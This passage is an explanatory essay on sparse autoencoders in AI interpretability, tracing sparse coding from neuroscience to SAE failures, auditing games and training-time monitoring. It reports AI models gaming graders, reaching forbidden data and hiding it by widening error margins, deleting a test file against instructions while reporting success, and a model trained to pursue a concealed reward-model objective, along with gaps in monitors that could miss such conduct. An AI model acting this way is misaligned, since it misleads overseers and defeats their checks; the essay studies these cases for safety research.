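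After about 400,000 patches, nearly all the patterns had become small edges at various angles and scales. They averaged 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for real cells, and each covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency, compared with about 1.5 for real cells. Principal components analysis, a standard way of summarising data, produced patterns that spread across the whole patch, and most of them resembled no known cell.

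The resemblance counted as an outside check because physiologists had measured the cells independently, and the algorithm received only photographs. The comparison could have failed, as it did for principal components. The resemblance doesn't prove that the brain uses this code. Olshausen and Field acknowledged that several other algorithms built on similar principles might produce the same patterns, and their own did not explain why some cells respond to the direction of movement. They also ran the algorithm on artificial images assembled from known parts, and it recovered the parts.

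### More concepts than dimensions

A year later, Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined codes with more patterns than the images have effective dimensions. Alignment researchers needed this version for models such as Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, which has 2,304 numbers in each residual-stream activation but presumably uses far more concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents features as directions and fits in more directions than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

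*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Suppose the colours point in three evenly spaced directions in a plane:

$$\text{red} = (1, 0), \qquad \text{green} = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \text{blue} = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

We measure how much of a colour a point contains by taking the point's dot product with that colour's direction and replacing any negative result with zero. A pure red point gives 1 for red and $-\tfrac12$ for each of the other colours, which becomes zero, so the reading is correct. Red and green together land on $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which reads as half-strength red and half-strength green. All three together land on the origin, the same point as no colour at all. The scheme works as long as the colours seldom occur together.

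*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), from a team at Anthropic, showed that small networks learn arrangements of this kind. The networks had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, a network gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the rest. When they were active less often, it stored four, as two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When they were rarer still, it stored all five as a pentagon. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats interference between features as distortion in a compression scheme, which increases as more features share the same dimensions. A large model has many more than two dimensions, so its directions can overlap much less. The cosine between two random directions, which measures their overlap, is typically about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02, in Gemma's activations, while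 any two of the three colours have a cosine of −0.5.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model does store features this way, sparse coding might find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on activations from one layer of the model. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, often 32 times as long:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

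ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers call each entry of $z$ a latent, to distinguish it from the model's own features. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with the same two parts as in 1996:

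$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

Without the sparsity penalty, many sets of strengths would fit equally well. The three colour directions add up to zero, so the strengths $(1,0,0)$ and $(2,1,1)$ give the same red point, but the penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and $4\lambda$ for the second. After training, researchers collect passages that strongly activate a latent and write a label for it, or have a language model write one.

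Olshausen and Field solved for the best weights separately for each image patch. An SAE instead uses an encoder to compute the weights in a single step, which is faster but can give a worse answer.

The penalty also makes the latents too weak. For a single feature of strength $a$, the latent value $z$ that minimises $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$ is $a - \lambda/2$. Two later designs avoid this. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest latents and set the rest to zero, so they need no penalty on size. JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a learned threshold and penalise the number of active latents rather than their strength.

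In 2023 Trenton Bricken's team at Anthropic and a separate group that included Hoagy Cunningham found latents in small language models for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. The following year, Adly Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. Adoption was rapid, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) cites researchers who had early hopes to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which might make it possible to check that a model will never lie.

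### Assumptions at home and in a language model

Sparse coding needs sources that are rarely active. Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images meet this condition, and it seems plausible for much of language, since most concepts are absent from most sentences. But it can't hold for everything a model represents. A text's language, for example, is a property of every token. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) also points out that a useful chess concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare.

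The method also treats every source as a single direction. The residual stream is a sum of the layers' outputs, but each concept may not contribute one fixed direction to it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated shape. For example, a model might arrange the days of the week around a circle, which takes up two dimensions. An SAE can cover a circle with several latents, but their positions are partly arbitrary.

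The largest difference is how the dictionary is used. In 1996 the patterns had to resemble simple cells as a population, but did not have to match particular cells. Alignment researchers label, monitor and edit latents one at a time, so they need each latent to match a particular concept that the model uses. In Houkes and Zwart's terms, this makes the transfer creative, and the success in neuroscience is little evidence of whether it should work. Some mathematical results give conditions under which a dictionary can be recovered. For example, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a new training algorithm finds all the true features when the data follow a particular statistical model, but it is not yet known whether the activations of real language models fit this description.

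### Tests with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so the clearest tests use artificial data whose features are known, as Olshausen and Field's second check did. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. It then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so both settings matched the data.

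When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none. With BatchTopK, for example, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any latent. Those three designs still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which researchers would normally consider a reasonably good reconstruction. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most common. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, so an SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well without recovering most of the features behind them.

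This test is harder than the real task in one respect, because its features interfere with one another more. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, random overlaps disturb the reading of each feature by about $\sqrt{20/100}$, or 45% of a typical feature's strength. With 160 active in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the disturbance would be about 26%. But the 45% disturbance didn't stop TopK from recovering the features when they were equally common. The artificial features were also independent of one another, which should have made them easier to separate than the features of real text.

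Recovery also depends heavily on settings that nobody knows how to choose for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment from *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* with 128 known features. TopK recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 latents active, but 23.4% when it kept 50. The new algorithm from *Taming Polysemanticity* recovered 100% when the feature frequencies it assumed covered the true range, and 3.9% when they didn't.

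How well an SAE recovers features also depends on the scale of the activations along each direction. A model's final matrix, which turns activations into scores for the next token, stretches some directions much more than others. If it stretches one direction 100 times as much as another, an error along the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error as an equal error along the second, so training concentrates on the first. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, compared SAEs trained on the same artificial data with and without this stretching. The average cosine between known features and their matched latents was 0.506 with stretching and 0.913 without it. When they instead generated the features in the stretched coordinates, the average was 0.84 with stretching and 0.48 without it. The stretched and unstretched data contain the same information,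 and in a real model nobody knows which coordinates suit the features.

### Random baselines in real models

For real activations, researchers have relied on indirect measures of quality, such as whether a latent has a clear meaning. Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE would do on these measures if part of it couldn't learn. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three crippled versions. One had its dictionary fixed at random directions. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The last had its encoder's directions fixed at random, which largely determined in advance which activations would trigger each latent. The results for BatchTopK were:

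| | Fully trained | Dictionary near random start | Dictionary fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on detecting a concept. For the editing test, the researchers tried to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language. They also used one language model to label latents and another to predict from those labels which passages would activate each latent. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the one whose dictionary stayed close to its random starting values.

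These baselines are only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any target perpendicular to that point, so it can learn a good deal. The encoder could also learn what should activate each latent. When the encoder's directions were fixed at random, only about 30% of latents had labels that gave more than 70% accuracy. Full training still gave a statistically significant advantage in about two thirds of the comparisons on concept detection and editing. The experiment shows that high scores on these measures are weak evidence that an SAE has found true features. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the measures rather than a judgment of SAEs.

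Heap and colleagues took Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the latents' labels predicted when the latents were active about as well as they did for the trained models. In a control, they kept a trained model's weights but replaced its input for each token with new random numbers every time the token occurred, and the labels' accuracy fell to near chance. A likely explanation is that text is itself sparse and a random network preserves much of that structure, so an SAE can find latents for particular words without finding anything the model learned.

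One difference was that latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, while those in the randomised models kept responding to only one or a few. SAEs therefore seem to detect something the models learned in training, but the usual scores mostly don't measure it.

This makes it hard to improve SAEs, because researchers choose between designs by comparing scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests. On artificial data, a test based on removing spurious correlations ranked a perfect SAE, built with the true features, below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. On Gemma, scores on this test and one other could fall as training continued. Only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish similar SAEs, and four of those seven measure reconstruction,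 which Korznikov and colleagues found can be good even when recovery is poor. The most reliable of the other three was a version of the concept-detection test that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five.

### Split, absorbed and missing features

Some failures follow from the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with L" and "lion" are perpendicular directions, and the token "lion" contains one unit of each. Using a separate latent for each direction adds $2\lambda$ to the loss, while using a single latent along their sum adds $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$. Training therefore tends to produce a "lion" latent that includes the first letter, and the "starts with L" latent does not activate on that word. Researchers call this absorption. TopK SAEs also favor the combined latent, because it uses one of the limited number of active latents instead of two. In a related problem, feature splitting, a larger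 SAE replaces one latent with several more specific ones.

Absorption matters for safety because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, information can be present even when its latent is inactive. Someone who monitors a latent labelled "deception" could miss a common kind of deception that has its own latent.

Other features never appear in the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) notes that Templeton's largest SAE, with 34 million latents, had features for only about 60% of them. SAEs that O'Neill and colleagues trained only on medical text explained 15–20% more of the variance than general-purpose SAEs of the same size. Some improvement was to be expected, since a narrower subject leaves less to explain, but the result suggests that general-purpose SAEs use up their latents on common patterns and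 miss rarer ones.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

If SAEs found a model's true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random initialization, then matched their latents one to one. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other SAE. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. For smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and when nine were compared, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings, so each run seems to miss concepts that another run would find.

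Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did, even though TopK was the best design at recovering artificial features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent had a close match in the other runs. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, since GPT-2 is much smaller than the model they studied and this test compared only decoder directions. Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tended to respond to punctuation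 or fragments of words.

Together, the unstable latents occupied roughly the same subspace, meaning the same limited set of dimensions, in every run, so they weren't simply noise. Any two perpendicular arrows in a plane can serve as its axes, and SAEs that start from different random numbers similarly seem to end up with different axes for the same subspace.

### Is a partial dictionary good enough?

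Sparse coding's most important guarantee, that it finds the components that produced the data, has not carried over to AI models. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, without claiming that its latents are the features the model truly uses. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, built new SAEs from the ones that recurred most often, and trained them briefly. The resulting dictionaries were more stable and had nearly the same reconstruction quality.

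Korznikov and colleagues object that people use latents one at a time, so a dictionary whose latents are meaningful only in groups would undermine most applications. When they used five latents instead of one to detect a concept, the random baselines trailed by only 3–8%.

How much this matters depends on the task. A researcher who wants ideas about why a model behaved strangely can use a partial dictionary and check each idea by other means. It is no help to someone who wants to show that a model has no hidden goal, because the goal could be among the features that the dictionary lacks. (Whether SAEs have been useful in practice is a separate question.)

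SAEs may have failed because they are bad at finding the definite set of features a model uses, or because no such set exists and every dictionary is just one way of dividing up the same space. The evidence so far doesn't settle which. SAEs missed most of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial features, which existed by construction, so a similar failure in a real model is no evidence that features don't exist. Disagreement between runs doesn't settle it either. When Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data whose true features lay within a few dimensions, their SAEs found the right subspace but not the individual features. Perfect agreement would also be inconclusive, since every run could share the same bias.

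Better evidence would have to come from outside the SAE. For a London borough with no latent, researchers could use labelled text to look for a direction that represents it, then shift the activation along that direction and see whether only the model's answers about that borough change. If this worked for most of the missing concepts, SAEs would be at fault for missing them. For a subspace that every run finds but divides differently, researchers could test whether the model's later layers respond differently to some axes than to others. If a few axes each changed only one behaviour and the directions between them changed a mixture, those axes would be good candidates for true features. If every choice of axes worked equally well, there would be no right dictionary for that part of the model. The answer may differ between concepts, since a circle of weekdays has no natural axes and a legal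 term might well have its own direction.

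## Did sparse autoencoders help with safety work?

An SAE can miss many of a model's features and still be useful. If one of its latents reliably activates when a user asks for help with a crime, a company could use it to screen requests, whether or not the latent is one of the model's true features. In early 2025, two groups tested SAEs on tasks like this, which can be scored without knowing what an SAE is. They compared the SAEs with simpler methods that used the same activations.

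### Spotting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried to detect whether a user means harm. They trained classifiers on the activations that 4,046 prompts produced in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful prompts came from one public collection and the harmless ones from another, and some of the harmful prompts included added jailbreaks. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with two jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a dangerous request followed by an instruction to capitalize the text.

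The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that can use every number in the activation. The SAE classifiers could use only one latent, or up to 50. The researchers expected the linear probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompt and the SAE classifiers to do better on unfamiliar ones, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training data.

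The researchers scored each classifier by how often it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, called AUC. The linear probe scored 1.0 on new prompts of the familiar kind and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent scored lower. Classifiers with five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts, but their scores fell more than the linear probe's on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

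The gap might have arisen because the SAEs were not trained on Gemma's own chat responses. Further training on chats improved the results but didn't close the gap. A more informative experiment used linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. These probes scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction therefore seems to leave out some of the information that carries over to new jailbreaks.

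SAEs did help with the experiment itself. Among the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the researchers found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too, since it could otherwise have learned to detect question marks.

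### A wider test

A single task might happen to suit linear probes, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They tested how much a practitioner would gain by adding SAE classifiers to a toolkit of five standard methods. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, so that the test results could not influence the choice. They then repeated the process with SAE classifiers in the toolkit.

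With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score went down slightly. The researchers then made the task harder in ways that might favour SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. Because flipped labels also spoil the validation data, they tested that condition by comparing one SAE classifier directly with one standard classifier. SAEs gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of these conditions. They also tended to do worse on eight datasets where the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts.

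For one of those eight, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". One latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the prompts because it didn't activate on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was a fair description of the English examples it was based on, but didn't indicate that the latent would miss the phrase in French.

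Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that SAE classifiers were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology. Their classifiers used the highest value each latent reached anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach on 60 datasets, the share on which SAEs outperformed the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then improved the baseline in an equivalent way, using a classifier that learns how much weight to give each token, and the share fell to 8.7%, which means more than half of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

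The SAE also led researchers to labelling errors in a well-known grammar dataset. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but it often activated on sentences that the dataset labelled as correct. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of the dataset's labels. When the researchers went back to an ordinary classifier, it pointed to the same kind of errors.

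### Was detection a fair test?

Samuel Marks, who studies auditing methods at Anthropic, objected to judging the quality of SAEs by these experiments. Even if an SAE split every activation perfectly into concepts that people understand, a classifier that could use only a few of them might generalise no better than a linear probe. On this view, the experiments test whether classifiers do better when they rely on a small number of sensible concepts. If so, Marks argued, the results count against interpretability research in general more than against SAEs. He thought a fairer test would have a person read the latents' labels and rule out the latents that shouldn't matter.

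Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using a language model instead of a person. On two of three datasets, dropping latents that looked irrelevant raised the AUC on unfamiliar prompts by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the drop in the classifiers' AUC when the prompts changed.

A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that if researchers justify SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs should be useful on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. The team member would have accepted a close second place, but the size of the gap suggested to them that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor. They added that the team lost confidence in SAEs and later changed strategy because of several failures, not just this one.

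Marks seems right about what the experiment can show. Smith and colleagues themselves said they had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. But a company that wants to filter harmful requests doesn't need to know why the linear probe is better.

Marks was more interested in cases where nobody can collect labelled examples of what they want to control. In earlier work, he and others had used SAE latents to remove the influence of gender from a classifier that read people's biographies, without any data that separated gender from what the classifier was supposed to predict. A linear probe can't do this, because it needs that data. However, simply deleting gendered words later proved to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, and he became less confident that the method would work on harder ones.

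### Steering a model into another language

Researchers also use latents to change what a model does. Steering means adding a vector to the model's activations while it writes, to try to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests this on a task with an obvious right answer, making a model reply in a particular language. The benchmark uses 70 open-ended English questions and their translations into 31 other languages, and tests how well a method steers the answers to all of them into each of the 32 languages. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and a rating of their relevance, so a method that fails on either gets a low score.

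The plain method takes the average activation on text in the target language, subtracts the average on text in the source language, and adds a multiple of the difference. The SAE version does the same subtraction with latents and uses the decoder to convert the result back into an activation. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the plain method scored 84.5 and the SAE version 42.3, with the plain method ahead in all 32 languages. Most of the gap came from language control, as the plain method got the right language 83.5% of the time and the SAE version 29.5%. Adding an instruction such as "Respond in German" to the question scored 67.7.

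It is tempting to conclude that SAEs represent languages badly, but the two methods are more alike than their scores suggest. Every activation equals the SAE's reconstruction plus an error $e$. Averaging over the text in each language and subtracting gives

$$\bar{x}_{\text{target}} - \bar{x}_{\text{source}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,(\bar{z}_{\text{target}} - \bar{z}_{\text{source}}) + (\bar{e}_{\text{target}} - \bar{e}_{\text{source}})$$

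The left side is the plain method's direction, and the first term on the right is the SAE's. The two directions differ only by the language information in the errors. That difference could be large if the SAE's training data contained little text in some of the languages. *CLaS-Bench* suggests both reconstruction error and limited language coverage as possible causes.

But the two methods also differed in other ways. Ready-made SAEs existed for only five of the model's layers, and the SAE version steered at layer 25 while the plain method steered at layer 20. Both used a strength of 5, but this number set the size of the change to the activation in the plain method and to the latents in the SAE version, and these changes need not be equally large. *CLaS-Bench* also gives 15 as the best strength for the SAE but lists 5 among the settings used, so the SAE may not have been run at its best strength.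 Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the result establishes an advantage for the whole plain procedure as it was run, but does not isolate the SAE as the cause. Isolating it would require steering at the same layer with vectors of the same length.

Other results are mixed. *CLaS-Bench* cites an experiment in which changing a single latent switched a model's language with up to 90% success. It also cites AxBench, an English-language benchmark of steering and concept detection, where simple baselines beat SAEs and prompting generally did best. So far nobody has shown that SAEs steer models better than other methods when researchers can already write examples of the behaviour they want.

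### A model with a hidden objective

In all of these tests, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Researchers originally hoped SAEs would also reveal things nobody had thought to look for, and testing that requires a model with a property the testers don't know about.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective. They started with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 and trained it on invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from a group at Oxford, that listed 52 quirks shared by all reward models. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, for example, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these quirks while hiding why. The model also began to act on quirks that this further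 training had not covered, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective, and SAEs were among the tools that helped. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not find it. In a comment on the work, Neel Nanda, a co-author of both negative studies on detection, described auditing games as one of the best ways so far to test how useful such techniques are. But Marks and colleagues also found that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline for this game.

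Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic next replaced the human teams with AI agents, which let them rerun the investigation with different tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the flawed model, including the invented Oxford documents, but failed with an SAE trained on other data. So the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data. Such a search would be little help with a real model whose flaw came from a few documents in an enormous collection, or from no particular document.

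### From a dictionary to sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried replacing the dictionary with ordinary text. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, takes a single activation $x$ and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, produces an estimate $\hat{x}$ of the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training reduces $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, the same error as in an SAE. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because its output is words, which can't be adjusted slightly the way numbers can. Its reward is higher when the error is smaller.

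This objective doesn't require the text to make sense. The two copies could have developed a private code, and some early runs did degenerate into garbled text. To avoid this, the researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text passages, then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that starting point. The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance after this first stage and 60–80% after full training. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

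An NLA keeps the SAE's idea of compressing an activation into a description and checking whether the activation can be rebuilt from it, which needs no labels. It drops everything that came from sparse coding, namely the dictionary, the sum of directions and the sparsity penalty. As a result, nobody has to work out what a latent means, and a rare concept doesn't need its own latent. The drawback is that nobody can trace how an explanation was produced. An SAE latent is a fixed and fairly simple calculation on the activation, whereas the verbalizer that writes an NLA's explanations is a whole language model, and its output may include guesses.

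The explanations are often wrong. Given a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, one explanation included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The rate of such inventions stayed about the same throughout training. Statements about a passage's general theme were more reliable than statements about names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could measure accuracy only for claims about the input, which they could check against the text. The claims that matter most for safety are about what the model represents internally, and researchers have no reference to check those against.

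The researchers therefore treat the explanations as leads. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had classed the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

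Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared a natural language autoencoder (NLA) with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in an auditing game, where agents with different combinations of tools tried to find a model's hidden objective. Both autoencoders were trained on general data that excluded the Oxford documents. Agents with the NLA found the objective 12–15% of the time without access to the audited model's training data. Agents without the NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had latents for particular quirks, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models, which the agents had to discover.

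This advantage is real but limited, since the agents still failed more than five times out of six. The NLA also started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the documents, while the SAE had to learn everything from the general data. Output from an NLA trained at a later layer contained no mention of reward models, and an investigator of a real model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When agents could search the pretraining data, which contained the Oxford documents, they did well with search alone and the NLA added nothing. All of these results come from one flawed model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers 56 models with hidden behaviours, which should allow broader comparisons.

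### SAE features in a system card

Despite these results, Anthropic kept using SAEs. In April 2026 it released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of partners. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and risks, describes Anthropic's first use of SAE features to monitor training at this scale.

Anthropic listed worrying concepts, such as deception and cheating on tasks, and used an automated procedure to find latents that matched them. It regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those in which one of these latents reached the top 1% of its usual range. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed the uninteresting ones, for instance those where the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

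In one flagged episode, a latent labelled "strategic manipulation" activated while the model searched the computer's files for the criteria it would be scored on, which it eventually found. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated. Emptying them was a valid solution, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally.

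Anthropic sometimes fixed problems it found through the monitoring, so this work was useful in practice. The company never rewarded or penalised the model directly for its latents' activity, which could have taught the model to misbehave without activating them.

Latents also helped to interpret some rare cover-ups by earlier versions of the model. In one case the model had been told not to read certain database records, but its search was too broad and returned the answer to its task. It submitted the number without saying where it came from, and widened the stated margin of error so that the answer wouldn't look suspicious. No worrying latents were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests the leak was an accident, but latents for cheating and for avoiding suspicion became active afterwards.

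Thousands of latents may be active over a long transcript, so a researcher who looks through them can probably find a few whose labels fit almost any account. One of Anthropic's two main cross-checks was a verbalizer of the kind used in NLAs, which described the model in the database case as trying to keep "plausible deniability". Agreement between the verbalizer and the sparse autoencoder is some evidence for an interpretation, because the two tools have different weaknesses. But they aren't fully independent, since both use the same model's activations, and the verbalizer also invents details.

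The other check was steering, which can show whether a latent's direction affects behaviour. In one episode, the model had searched a running program's memory for login credentials it lacked. Anthropic reran the episode while pushing the activations along the direction of a latent for "unsafe and risky code". Pushing against this direction made the search less common, and the model went about its task by ordinary means. Pushing moderately in favour of it also made the search less common, because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic's explanation is that the latent represents both the risky action and something like disapproval of it. The direction did affect behaviour, but a researcher relying on its label would have predicted the wrong effect.

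In another episode, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify any, then reported success. At about 10% of the tokens, the verbalizer's explanations referred to how a grader would judge the deletion, though the model never mentioned grading in its own text. The SAE had an active latent for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to believe the verbalizer and suggested that the SAE might have been too small to learn the feature.

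### Where SAEs earn their place

When researchers already know what they want to detect and have labelled examples of it, they have little reason to prefer an SAE to a linear probe. The case for SAEs is better when researchers need ideas about what to investigate. The question-mark latent and the grammar latent both led to faults that nobody had been looking for, which a person could confirm by reading the data. Smith and colleagues still recommend SAEs for exploring such mysterious behaviour, though they no longer expect SAEs to transform the field.

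The evidence for this role is weaker than it looks because most of it is examples without a baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline, simpler methods revealed the same faults. The auditing game comes closest to a controlled test of whether a tool suggests good hypotheses, and SAEs trained on general data did not reliably help there.

SAEs need less compute than the verbalizer, the method that beat them. A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, which makes it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript or a whole training run. An SAE needs only a small calculation per token. A developer can therefore use an SAE to pick out suspicious transcripts from a very large number, then examine those with the verbalizer and human reviewers. This works only for concepts that have a latent. Mythos Preview's SAE had no latent for the model reasoning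 about its grader, so a developer who relied on it to find transcripts with such reasoning would have found none and might have concluded that none existed.

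## Did neuroscience's decoding and lesion methods do better?

The linear probes that outperformed sparse autoencoders at spotting harmful requests are a version of a neuroscience method called decoding. Since about 2000, neuroscientists have trained classifiers on brain activity to tell what a person is looking at. Alignment researchers also use a version of the lesion study, a much older method in which neuroscientists observe what an animal or patient can no longer do after damage to one part of the brain.

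### Reading a picture from a brain scan

Functional MRI measures blood oxygen, which rises where neurons have been active, in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. In 2001 James Haxby and colleagues scanned six people looking at pictures from eight categories, such as faces, cats, houses and chairs. They averaged each person's brain pattern for each category over half the scans. They checked whether a pattern from the other half resembled its own category more than another one, and it did in 96% of the comparisons. The method still worked when they left out the voxels that responded most strongly to a category, so information about faces was not confined to a "face area".

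In 2005, Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong trained linear classifiers on fMRI scans to identify which of eight angles a set of stripes had. A single voxel covers too many neurons, with too many preferred angles, to reveal the angle, but slight imbalances in these preferences, combined across many voxels, were enough. When a person looked at two overlapping sets of stripes, the classifiers could also identify which set the person was paying attention to.

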